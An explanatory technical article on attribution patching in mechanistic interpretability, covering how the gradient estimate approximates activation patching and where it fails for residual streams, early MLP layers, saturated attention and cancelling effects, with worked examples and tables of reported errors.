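# Where attribution patching breaks down: residual streams, early MLP layers and LayerNorm

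## Attribution patching and the measurement it approximates

Attribution patching is a fast way to estimate which internal parts of a language model matter for a particular answer. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does by the computations inside it. Activation patching tests a part directly by replacing its output with the value it takes on a different prompt, recomputing everything that comes after it, and measuring how the answer changes. This requires a separate run of the model for every part. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one gradient, which gives the rate at which the answer changes when each internal number changes a little. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposed the method as a way to find the parts worth testing with activation patching. It reported that the estimates were close for small parts such as single attention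 heads, but poor for whole residual streams and the first MLP layer.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers. It has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is a standard test bed in this field. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, and every layer in every block adds its output to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. At any token position, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer also reads its input from the stream, so whatever one layer contributes to a later one travels through this sum.

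Each block has an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer moves information between token positions using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes an attention pattern (how much weight to put on each token so far), gathers information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The first MLP, in the first block, is called MLP0 in much of the literature.

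Before a layer reads the stream, LayerNorm centres the vector and divides it by its standard deviation. Layers write to the stream by addition, but because of this division, the effect of adding something depends on how large everything else in the stream is. After the last block and one more LayerNorm, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit gets the highest probability.

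A researcher can patch a residual stream, an MLP output, a head or a neuron, usually at one token position. Each of these places is called a site.

### Testing one site

Nanda's running example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had used in *Interpretability in the Wild* to reverse-engineer part of GPT-2 Small. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the right continuation is " Mary", the name that appears only once. (The leading space is part of the token.) Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" makes " John" the right continuation.

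The metric is the logit of " Mary" minus the logit of " John", so it is positive when the model favours Mary. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small had an average logit gap of 3.56 in favour of the correct name and gave that name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the three runs of activation patching in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. First, the source run uses the prompt that will supply the replacement, and the researcher saves its activations. Next, the base run uses the other prompt and gives the unpatched value of the metric. The third run repeats the base run but overwrites the activation at one site with the saved one, after which the model computes the remaining layers as usual. The exact effect of the patch is the metric in the third run minus the metric in the base run. Zhang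 and Nanda divide this by the difference in the metric between the source and base runs, so that 0 means the patch did not change the metric and 1 means that patching a single site moved it all the way to its source-run value.

When Nanda patched the residual stream at each layer and position, only the position of the second "John" mattered in the early layers, since that is where the prompts differ. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position, where the model makes its prediction, and it stayed there. Patching positions before the changed name had no effect because their activations are identical in both runs.

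In both runs, the model has to recognise English, detect that a name should come next and track which names are available. Because the prompts differ by only one word, these steps are shared, and patching picks out only the computation that depends on the changed word. An older way of corrupting a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods can identify different attention heads. They prefer swapping the word because they have tentative evidence that noise breaks mechanisms the researcher wants to observe.

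The logit difference helps in the same way, because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. However, Nanda found that GPT-2 Small has a built-in bias towards " John" of about 1 logit, a third of the total difference in his example, and he averages over pairs with the names exchanged to remove it. A patch that only damages the output also scores well. If the metric runs from −3 to 3 and the damaged model gives both names equal logits, the metric is 0, and the patch appears to have recovered half the behaviour.

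The logit difference has a further advantage for a gradient-based method because it is close to a linear function of the final residual stream, while probabilities are not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. A linear estimate of the change in probability is therefore likely to be inaccurate.

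### From a re-run to a slope

Measuring each effect exactly takes one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for every pair of prompts. This is easy for a handful of layers but infeasible for neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron sites in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

The way out is a first-order Taylor expansion. Fix the base prompt and one site. Let *a* be the activation at that site in the base run, and let M(*a*) be the metric as a function of that activation, with the rest of the model free to respond downstream. Write δ for the patch, the source activation minus the base activation. The exact effect is

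M(*a* + δ) − M(*a*).

If M is nearly a straight line between the two points, this difference is roughly the distance moved times the slope at the start:

estimated effect = (source activation − base activation) · gradient of M at the base activation.

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Kramár and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used similar formulas to decide which parts of a neural network they could prune. Nanda supplied the version that takes the replacement from a second prompt.

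A made-up activation of three numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the rest of the model happens to compute

M(*a*) = 2*a*₁ − *a*₂ + *a*₁*a*₃,

with a base activation of (1, 2, 0) and a source activation of (2, 1, 0.5). The patch δ is (1, −1, 0.5). The slopes at the base are 2 + *a*₃ = 2 for the first number, −1 for the second and *a*₁ = 1 for the third. Multiplying entry by entry gives 2, 1 and 0.5, so the estimated effect is 3.5. The exact effect needs M at both ends: it is 0 at the base and 4 at the source, a change of 4. The missing 0.5 comes from the product *a*₁*a*₃. The slope for the third number was 1 because the first number was 1, but the patch moves the first number to 2 at the same time, and a gradient taken at the base cannot register that. With M purely linear, the estimate would have been exact for a patch of any size.

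### Every site from three passes

Attribution patching saves computation because a single backward pass gives the slopes for every site. The pass starts at the metric and moves back through the model layer by layer, using the chain rule to compute the slope of the metric with respect to every intermediate activation. Training uses these slopes to compute the gradients of the model's weights, while attribution patching uses them directly. One forward pass on the source prompt gives all the source activations, one forward pass on the base prompt gives all the base activations, and one backward pass on the base prompt gives all the slopes. Scoring any site then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

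Nanda estimates the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads across 48 layers. On a prompt of 100 tokens, there are 120,000 combinations of head and position, and activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, roughly 30,000 times fewer. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that mattered.

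The scores are also additive. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, an MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Because the formula is a sum over individual numbers, a researcher can compute the scores once at the finest grain and then add them up for any group of interest.

Attribution scores can be added within a layer but not across layers. If a head in layer 7 influences the answer only through a head in layer 8, the slope at the layer 7 head already includes the route through layer 8, so adding the two heads' scores counts the same effect twice. Even within a layer, the estimate is additive but the model may not be. If two neurons reinforce each other, the exact effect of patching both is larger than the sum of their separate effects, but the estimate for the pair is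 still the sum of their individual scores.

### Which run is the base

Papers usually call one prompt "clean" and the other "corrupted", but they differ on which one to patch. Nanda copies clean activations into the corrupted run and so takes the gradient there. Kramár and colleagues do the reverse, taking the gradient on the clean run. Two 2026 papers with two authors in common also differ. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the estimate as a linearisation around the corrupted activation, while *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) starts from the clean prompt. The terms "base run" and "source run" avoid this ambiguity. The base run receives the patch and is the run on which the gradient is taken, whichever prompt it uses.

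The two patching directions measure different things. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that is active only if both A and B are. Restoring A alone in the corrupted prompt does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean prompt deactivates C. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough to activate it, and corrupting either one alone has no effect. So one head can have a large effect in one direction and none in the other, even when both effects are computed exactly.

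The approximation error also depends on the patching direction. In the three-number example, swapping base and source gives slopes of 2.5, −1 and 2 and an estimated effect of −4.5, while the exact effect is −4. The same two activations give an underestimate in one direction and an overestimate in the other. In a real model, the swap also changes the rest of the run, because everything the patch does not affect now comes from the other prompt. Anyone comparing scores with published ones therefore has to check the direction first.

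### Screening before testing

Nanda presents attribution patching as an exploratory method, in which one computes all the scores and then checks the largest with activation patching. Kramár and colleagues rank the sites by the absolute size of the estimated effect, then measure the exact effects in that order, a stage they call verification. Over a set of prompt pairs, they average the absolute values so that a site's positive effects on some prompts don't cancel its negative effects on others.

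Under this procedure, false negatives take far more forward passes to detect than false positives. A false positive is a site with a large estimate and hardly any exact effect, and it wastes only the one forward pass that exposes it. A false negative is a site with a large exact effect and a small estimate, so it sits far down the list, where researchers don't look. Among the 120,000 head-and-position sites of GPT-2 XL, for example, a researcher who tests the top 1,000 will weed out every false positive among them, but will find an important head ranked 60,000th only after running half of the exhaustive sweep that the method was supposed to avoid. Kramár and colleagues therefore judge methods by the total number of forward passes needed to find and verify the sites with the largest exact effects.

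Nanda defends attribution patching partly by arguing that it mostly breaks where activation patching breaks too. The argument is fair for some cases, such as backup heads, which take over when another head fails and cause problems for both methods. It is less convincing for the residual stream, where activation patching clearly showed information moving from the second name to the last position, but Nanda's own scatter plots show that attribution patching estimates the effects poorly.

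Attribution patching is still in regular use, often in a variant that scores the connections between components and averages the gradient over several points instead of taking it only at the base. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) applied this variant to steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that a user adds to the residual stream to make a chat model refuse a request or comply with it. Their largest model, Qwen 3 8B, has 195,865 connections from the steered layer onward, too many to patch one by one over a dataset. Keeping the highest-scoring 8% or so was enough to recover 85% of the steering effect, while Gemma 2 2B needed about 10%. Zhang and colleagues use the plain version on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the main baseline they try to beat is the old method of verifying the largest estimates.

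Cheng and colleagues test the chosen connections as a group rather than one at a time. The group can pass even if some of its members have badly wrong scores, provided it includes enough of the important connections. This is good enough for showing that a small part of the model carries a behaviour. But a claim about a particular layer or head depends on that site's own score, and the site's size and position greatly affect how accurate that score is.

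## Which parts of a model get wrong scores

Nanda tested attribution patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small by plotting each site's estimated effect against its exact effect. He began with the largest sites, which were the residual stream at each block and the output of each attention layer and MLP layer. The estimates were poor for the residual streams and the first MLP layer but good for all the other sites.

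He then tested the components inside the attention layers. A head computes a query at the position that is gathering information, and a key and a value at each position it could gather from. The match between query and keys sets the attention pattern, and the values are what the head copies. The estimates were good for queries, keys, values, attention patterns and head outputs. It made little difference whether he patched a head at all positions together or one at a time, since most heads act at a single pair of positions.

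Nanda's residual-stream estimates were the wrong size but still gave a rough picture of where the information was. For backup heads, attribution patching instead overestimated the effect. Their attention patterns change in nonlinear ways that cancel out over the whole step from base to source, so the exact effect is small. The gradient at the base reflects only the start of that step, so it gives the head a large score. Nanda is happy with this error because it draws attention to a head that is involved.

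### Nanda's guesses and the later tests

All this concerns one task in one small model. For other cases Nanda offered a list of guesses, which he called "wild speculations" with limited empirical backing. He expected bad scores in these situations:

- The patch is large, such as a whole residual stream.
- The circuit relies heavily on MLPs, especially a few important ones. These are more likely to be saturated, meaning that a neuron's input lies where its nonlinear function is almost flat and the gradient is close to zero.
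- The site is early in a circuit in which many layers build on one another. He expected the embeddings to be worst of all.
- The answer depends on several features changing together.
- A crucial attention weight starts very close to 0 or 1.

He expected accurate scores for single heads or neurons, for components near the end of a circuit, for circuits that mostly move information between positions, and for moderate changes, such as an attention weight going from 0.3 to 0.7.

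The guess about large patches has held up best. Zhang and Wang compared estimated and exact effects on factual prompts, making the second prompt by replacing the token at position 3 with a random one. For whole residual streams, the median relative error was 42.1% in GPT-2 Small and 45.4% in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model of similar design. For attention heads in the same two models, it was 5.1% and 4.1%. The error for heads was also low in two newer models, at 5.4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.4% in Gemma-2-2B. *RelP* (2025), which proposes a replacement for attribution patching, also found attribution patching less reliable for the residual stream and the first MLP in GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M.

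MLPs are harder to judge because two tests gave different results. Nanda's plots for GPT-2 Small showed good estimates for every MLP but the first. Zhang and Wang later measured a median error of 45.6% for the MLP outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, as bad as for the residual streams. That model has 28 layers, so a bad first MLP alone could not have moved the median that far. Both results may be right, since the tests differ in model, prompts and measure. A median of relative errors counts a site with a tiny effect as much as one with a large effect, while on a scatter plot the sites with tiny effects cluster near zero, where their errors are hard to see. But the good estimates for GPT-2 Small's later MLPs may not carry over to newer models.

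Evidence is mixed on whether late sites are easier to estimate, as Nanda expected. In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the metric changes much faster along a patch in the first layer than in the last, which fits his expectation. Gemma-2-2B had no such trend. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the largest errors were in the middle of the network, in layers 11 to 15, where the heads that perform the task are. In Nanda's own experiment, estimates for the residual stream close to the output were poor, although he had expected them to be nearly perfect. He blamed LayerNorm, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports no improvement in a GPT-2 Small without it.

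A large site can also get an accurate score. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested the method layer by layer on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects correlated at 0.946, and the estimates put the layers in almost the right order. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, not significantly different from zero. For some of the input changes, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but fell further below the exact effects in later ones, the opposite of what Nanda's list would suggest. Neither the size of a site nor its depth predicts the error well enough across architectures to replace testing the model itself.

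The remaining guesses have had less direct testing. Kramár and colleagues built a correction for saturated attention. But the comparisons above group results by site and layer, so they cannot isolate cases where several features interact, or distinguish circuits that route information from those that compute something new.

### Edges between components

To learn how a circuit fits together, a researcher needs scores for edges, the connections that carry one component's output into a later component's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to every edge in a model and checked the scores on a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs. Its task was to complete docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside Python functions. Patching every edge exactly was feasible in this transformer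 but would have taken too much compute in GPT-2 Small.

A linear fit on the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took to mean that attribution patching makes an edge look about twice as important as it is. The model has no MLPs, so saturated neurons cannot have caused these errors.

The slope is weaker evidence of overestimation than it looks. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope for predicting the estimates from the exact effects is R² divided by the first slope, or 0.27 / 0.531 ≈ 0.51. By the same reading, the estimates would be about half as large as they should be. Both slopes are low mainly because the points are scattered.

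Individual edges provide better evidence. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the largest estimate and recorded the metric as they gradually moved the edge's activation from the clean value to the corrupted one. The metric rose quickly and then levelled off, so a straight line drawn from the starting slope ended far above the true endpoint. The other outliers they examined behaved the same way. These edges do have inflated scores, but they were also the most likely to show inflation, since overestimation often puts an edge at the top of a list of estimates.

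Despite the poor agreement, the edge scores found circuits well. Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the highest absolute scores and compared them with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand for IOI, docstrings and Greater-Than (a task about completing a plausible year). On average across the three tasks, this method recovered the known edges better than ACDC, a slower search that removes edges according to their exact effects. A ranking can therefore pick out most of a circuit even when its scores are badly wrong. The hand-made circuits are also imperfect, as Syed and colleagues concede, so matching them is only a rough test.

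Syed and colleagues also point out that attribution patching gives every edge, head and layer a score of exactly zero, whatever its real effect, if the metric is KL divergence. This metric measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the unpatched ones. It is zero before the patch and can never be negative, so the base run is at its minimum and the gradient there is zero. Using a logit difference as the metric avoids this problem.

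### Features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, plus an error term for the rest. Features are attractive sites to patch because many respond to something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns.

In the six-layer model Pythia-70M, the estimates for features and error terms were generally good but sometimes too low. The exceptions were again the first MLP and the residual stream in early layers. The prompts were 30 sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The girls that the teacher saw", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". Averaging the gradient over several points between base and source (integrated gradients) improved the estimates considerably.

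Zhang and Wang tested features of the residual stream at layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 Small, on 50 IOI prompts, and found that the features' scores had correlations of 0.9996 or more with the exact effects. So individual features can get excellent scores in GPT-2 Small even though whole residual streams get poor ones. But a few features with large effects can dominate such a correlation, and neither layer is early. In Pythia-70M, the early layers still got poor scores when the stream was split into features.

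### Too high in one test, too low in another

Attribution patching scored the docstring edges too high and some features in Pythia-70M too low. Both experiments took the gradient on the clean run, so the direction of patching does not explain the difference. Whether a score is too high or too low depends on how the metric's slope changes between the base and the source activation. The starting slope overestimates the effect if the metric climbs steeply at first and then flattens, and underestimates it if the metric starts flat and becomes steep later.

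Attribution patching can underestimate or overestimate the change in an attention weight. With all other attention scores held fixed, the weight on one token is a sigmoid function of that token's score. The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If the score is −4 in the base run and 0 in the source run, the weight rises from 0.018 to 0.5, a change of 0.482. But the slope at −4 is only 0.0177, so the estimate is 4 × 0.0177 = 0.071, about a seventh of the true change. If the runs are swapped, the slope at the starting score of 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is a fall of 1.0, about twice the true fall. That would take the weight from 0.5 to −0.5, which is impossible because attention weights can't be negative.

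The underestimate produces a false negative, and the overestimate produces a false positive, which Nanda considers much less serious. Someone who checks only the highest scores will mostly see overestimates and could easily conclude that the method's errors are mostly of this less serious kind.

### Small sites with large errors

Zhang and Wang's results for single neurons show that even a small site can get an inaccurate score. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when a neuron's value was patched before its nonlinear function and 4.3% when it was patched after. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. Both patches change a single number, but the effect of the earlier patch has to pass through one more nonlinearity.

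Heads have low median errors, but the median describes a typical head, and most heads have little to do with any particular task. Zhang and Wang's main measure therefore uses only the five components with the largest exact effects. They average the absolute errors on those five and divide by the difference between the largest and smallest exact effects. If the exact effects run from −0.2 to 0.8 and the five estimates are off by 0.3 on average, the error is 30%.

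They applied this to three tasks. For IOI they swapped the names, as in the example with John and Mary. Greater-Than uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the continuation should be a number above 32. The third task is factual recall. For the last two, the second prompt again had a random token at position 3. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token throughout. These are the errors before any correction, in percent:

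| Model | IOI | Greater-Than | Factual recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.07 | 44.06 | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 35.68 | 68.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80 | – | 41.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.53 | 7.41 | 51.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 19.51 | 53.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.82 |

The lowest figure is doubtful. Greater-Than requires a two-digit number that is a single token, but Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers, so Zhang and Wang left most of their other methods out of that row. Without that row, the lowest error is 14.80%.

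The errors depend more on the task than on the size of the model. Every factual-recall error is above 40%, while no IOI error is above 23%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama does slightly worse on IOI than GPT-2 Small. Random tokens may explain part of the difference between tasks, but Greater-Than uses them too and has much lower errors in Llama. Nanda's reassuring results for heads come from IOI, the one task where the method does consistently well.

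Pythia-410M has the widest gap in error between typical and important components. On factual prompts, its median head error was 4.1%, but the average error on its top five components was more than two-thirds of the range of effects. The two figures have different denominators, so their ratio means little, but they suggest that the errors are concentrated in the most important components. Zhang and colleagues found a similar concentration in GPT-2, where four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

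L4H11, a head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small, is a false negative. It belongs to the IOI circuit, and its exact effect of 0.765 is the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174, which is too low by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. A researcher who verified only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would not test it, even though 19 of those heads do belong in the top 20.

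A good ranking does not imply accurate sizes, or the reverse, so anyone reading a validation result has to check which of the two it measured. Zhang and Wang compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Among the tasks they ranked, Gemma-2-2B on factual recall had the highest τ, 0.72, but a top-five error of 51.71%. Pythia-410M on IOI had the lowest τ, 0.35, but an error of only 22.34%.

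These top-five results mainly concern attention heads. Zhang and Wang's error figures for whole residual streams come from a side experiment with 20 prompts on each of two older models. The most widely accepted claim, that residual streams get bad scores, therefore has less numerical evidence than the claims about heads. In the table below, "older models only" means GPT-2, Pythia and the small docstring model.

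| Site | Quality of the estimates | Evidence | Older models only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | Poor; median error 42–45% | Nanda; Zhang and Wang; *RelP* | Yes for the error figures; *RelP* also tested Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
| First MLP output | Poor | Nanda; *RelP* | Yes |
| Other MLP outputs | Good in GPT-2 Small; median error 45.6% over all layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Nanda; Zhang and Wang | No |
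| Attention layer output | Good | Nanda | Yes |
| Head output | Median error 4–7%, but often much worse for the most important heads | Nanda; Zhang and Wang | No |
| Queries, keys, values, attention patterns | Good | Nanda | Yes |
| Neuron, before its nonlinear function | Median error 33–35% | Zhang and Wang | Yes |
| Neuron, after its nonlinear function | Median error 4–6% | Zhang and Wang | Yes |
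| Edge between components | Weak agreement, R² 0.27; largest scores too high | Syed and colleagues | Yes |
| Autoencoder features, middle and late layers | Good to excellent; sometimes too low | Zhang and Wang; plots for Pythia-70M | Yes |
| Autoencoder features, first MLP and early residual stream | Poor | Plots for Pythia-70M | Yes |
| Whole layers of robot-control models | Correlation 0.946 in one model, 0.089 in another | *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* | No |

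## Judging whether a patch is too large for a linear estimate

A linear estimate misses any change in the metric's slope between the base and source activations, so its error depends on the length of the patch and how fast the slope changes along it.

### Linear, curvature and cubic terms

Zhang and Wang write the exact effect as a sum of three parts:

M(*a* + δ) − M(*a*) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

The first term, ∇M · δ, is the estimated effect. The second, ½δᵀHδ, is the curvature term, which makes up most of the error when the patch is small. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which shows how fast the slope for each number in the activation changes as any of the numbers changes. The remainder is Φ. If H changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the patch, then |Φ| is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch.

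Doubling the patch doubles the estimated effect, quadruples the curvature term and multiplies the bound on the remainder by eight. Relative to the estimated effect, the curvature term therefore doubles and the bound on the remainder quadruples.

For the made-up metric 2*a*₁ − *a*₂ + *a*₁*a*₃, the estimated effect is 3.5 and the exact effect is 4. The curvature term is the change in *a*₁ times the change in *a*₃, or 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which accounts for the whole difference. There is no remainder because the metric has no terms above second order. Doubling the patch to (2, −2, 1) doubles the estimate to 7 but quadruples the curvature term to 2, so the exact effect is 9 and the error grows from 14% of the estimate to 29%.

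In real models, the curvature term accounts for most of the typical error. When Zhang and Wang added it to the estimates for whole residual streams, the median error fell from 45.4% to 13.6% in Pythia-410M and from 42.1% to 14.2% in GPT-2 Small. The corrected error is still about three times the median error for attention heads without correction. For some patches, the remaining higher-order terms are so large that adding the curvature term makes the estimate worse. On IOI in Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the top five heads from 22% to 47%.

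The limit on the remainder is less useful in practice because L₃ is unknown. Zhang and Wang estimated it for attention heads by computing the curvature at three points along each patch, which can only underestimate it. The resulting limit held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The failures in GPT-2 Small were mostly in the first layer, where the median estimate of L₃ was 0.065, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle layers.

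### Large compared with the residual stream

The length of a patch alone doesn't show whether it is too large, because activations can have different scales in different models. In the same test, the median head patch had a length of 0.73 in GPT-2 Small and 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma's was more than six times as long, but its median head error was only slightly higher, at 7.4% against 5.1%.

Nanda argues that a patch is small or large relative to the rest of the residual stream, because LayerNorm rescales the stream before any layer reads it. Suppose a patch of length 3 lies at right angles to the stream. If the stream has a length of 30, the patch turns it by less than 6 degrees, and later layers read almost the same direction as before. If the stream has a length of 3, the same patch turns it by 45 degrees. (The rescaling is also a source of curvature itself, which a later section covers.)

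This explains why whole residual streams are the hardest case. Halfway through GPT-2 Small, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of 72 heads and six MLP layers. Patching the stream changes this whole sum, whereas patching one head changes a single term. If the base and source streams have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of *c*, the patch is √(2 − 2*c*) times as long as the stream. That is 0.45 times as long when *c* is 0.9, and just as long when *c* is 0.5. Early layers are also difficult because the sum has few terms at that point, so a single layer's output can be a large share of it.

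A researcher can compute this ratio from the saved activations without running the model again. But neither Nanda nor Zhang and Wang give a value above which the estimates fail. The ratio also ignores the patch's direction. A large patch has no effect if it lies in directions that no later layer uses, and a small one can still switch an attention head from one token to another.

### Features that change together

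A whole-stream patch also changes many features at once. Nanda illustrates the problem with the heads that copy the right name in the IOI task. To attend to " Mary", such a head needs both a query that encodes John as the repeated name and keys that encode which name is where, roughly like a logical AND. In his prompts, the names in the first clause stay the same, so a patch at the last position changes only the query, and the head's response depends on one changing feature. If the source prompt had different names in different places, the right behaviour would need the query and keys to change together. A gradient gives the effect of each change with the other held fixed, so adding the two effects misses the extra effect of making both changes at once.

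If a patch is the sum of changes to *n* features, δ = δ₁ + … + δₙ, the curvature term splits into *n* terms of the form ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ, one for each feature alone, and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 terms of the form δᵢᵀHδⱼ, one for each pair. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs may hardly interact, and positive and negative interactions may cancel, but the number of possible sources of error grows much faster than the number of features.

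In the made-up metric, all of the error is of this kind, because the gradient gives the correct estimate for each of the three changes taken separately.

Something similar may explain why individual autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small get almost perfect scores while whole residual streams have a median error of 42%. But each feature is also a much smaller patch than the stream, so its own curvature would be small anyway. Zhang and Wang scored the features only individually, so their results don't separate the two explanations. A researcher could test this by measuring the exact effect of patching each feature alone, adding up those effects and comparing the total with the exact effect of patching all the features together. A large gap would point to interactions between features.

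Patching at a later site can avoid the problem. In Nanda's example of recalling a fact about Bill Gates, patching only " Bill" or only " Gates" does badly, since the model needs both. Patching the output of a neuron that has combined them changes a single feature.

### An attention weight that starts near zero

A patch to a single query or key can also be too large for a linear estimate. In the earlier attention-weight example, one end of the patch lay on the steep middle of the sigmoid. Suppose instead that both ends lie on flat parts, with a weight of 0.01 in the base run and 0.95 in the source run. The patch then raises the score from −4.60 to 2.94, an increase of 7.54. The sigmoid's slope is the weight times one minus the weight, or 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 at the base. The estimated rise in the weight is therefore 7.54 × 0.0099 = 0.075, while the true rise is 0.94, more than 12 times as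 large.

With the runs swapped, the slope at the starting weight is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the estimate is a fall of 0.36. This is also too small, but the true change is now only 2.6 times the estimate. The same head on the same pair of prompts could rank near the bottom when patching in one direction and fairly high in the other.

Adding the curvature term does not correct either estimate. Starting from 0.01, it raises the predicted change from 0.075 to 0.35, which is still far too low. Starting from 0.95, it turns a predicted fall of 0.36 into one of 1.57, which would make the weight negative. Adding more terms starting from 0.01 doesn't help. The first four terms are 0.07, 0.28, 0.67 and 1.15, and the series diverges because, from that starting point, it converges only for changes in score of up to about 5.6.

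The backward pass multiplies by this small slope, 0.0099, on every path through this attention score. Attribution patching therefore also underestimates the effect of any earlier site, including the residual stream, that acts mainly by changing the score.

Kramár and colleagues found that the choice of base run matters. On IOI in Pythia-12B, their improved version of attribution patching did notably worse when they patched clean activations into the corrupted run than when they did the reverse. They had no satisfactory explanation for the difference. Saturation at the patched head is unlikely to be the reason, because their version already corrects for it.

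### Two causes of missed sites

Kramár and colleagues developed that improved version, AtP\*, by looking for false negatives. They compared each site's rank by estimated effect with its rank by exact effect, and found two common reasons why important sites ranked far down by estimated effect.

One cause of missed sites is saturated attention. A test in Pythia-12B used a prompt asking for the country of Barcelona, with activations patched in from the same prompt about Beijing. Many of the missed sites were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed an attention weight, as in the example above. The remedy is to compute this step exactly. For a query, this means combining the source run's query with the base run's keys, computing the new attention weights, subtracting the old ones, and multiplying the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights. In the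 example, the true change of 0.94 would replace the estimate of 0.075, and the linear approximation would apply only to the rest of the network.

Keys are harder to correct, because changing one key affects the attention of every later position. Recomputing all the weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square, using the fact that changing one token's score leaves the proportions among the other tokens' weights unchanged. Correcting every query and key in the model then takes less compute than two forward passes.

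The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects, which can turn a small error in one into a large relative error in their sum. A site affects the output directly by adding to the stream that the unembedding reads, and indirectly by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for an exact total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

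Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop for this problem. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then sums the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model where a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the site's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the estimate at 0.01. The final score is (1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10. This matches the exact effect only by coincidence, but the site does move up the list.

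Most of the evidence for the two remedies comes from plots. On the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement among attention sites came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst-ranked important neurons. To check that cancellation was responsible, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect of the most significant of these neurons by their total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. A ratio of 12.2 means that indirect effects cancel about 92% of the direct effect, which fits the explanation well. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between two indirect routes.

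GradDrop helps less when a researcher averages scores over many prompts. Whether two effects cancel depends on the prompt, so a site whose effects cancel on one pair of prompts will usually show up on another. Saturation is more persistent across prompts, and recomputing the attention weights still helped on a set of 120 IOI pairs.

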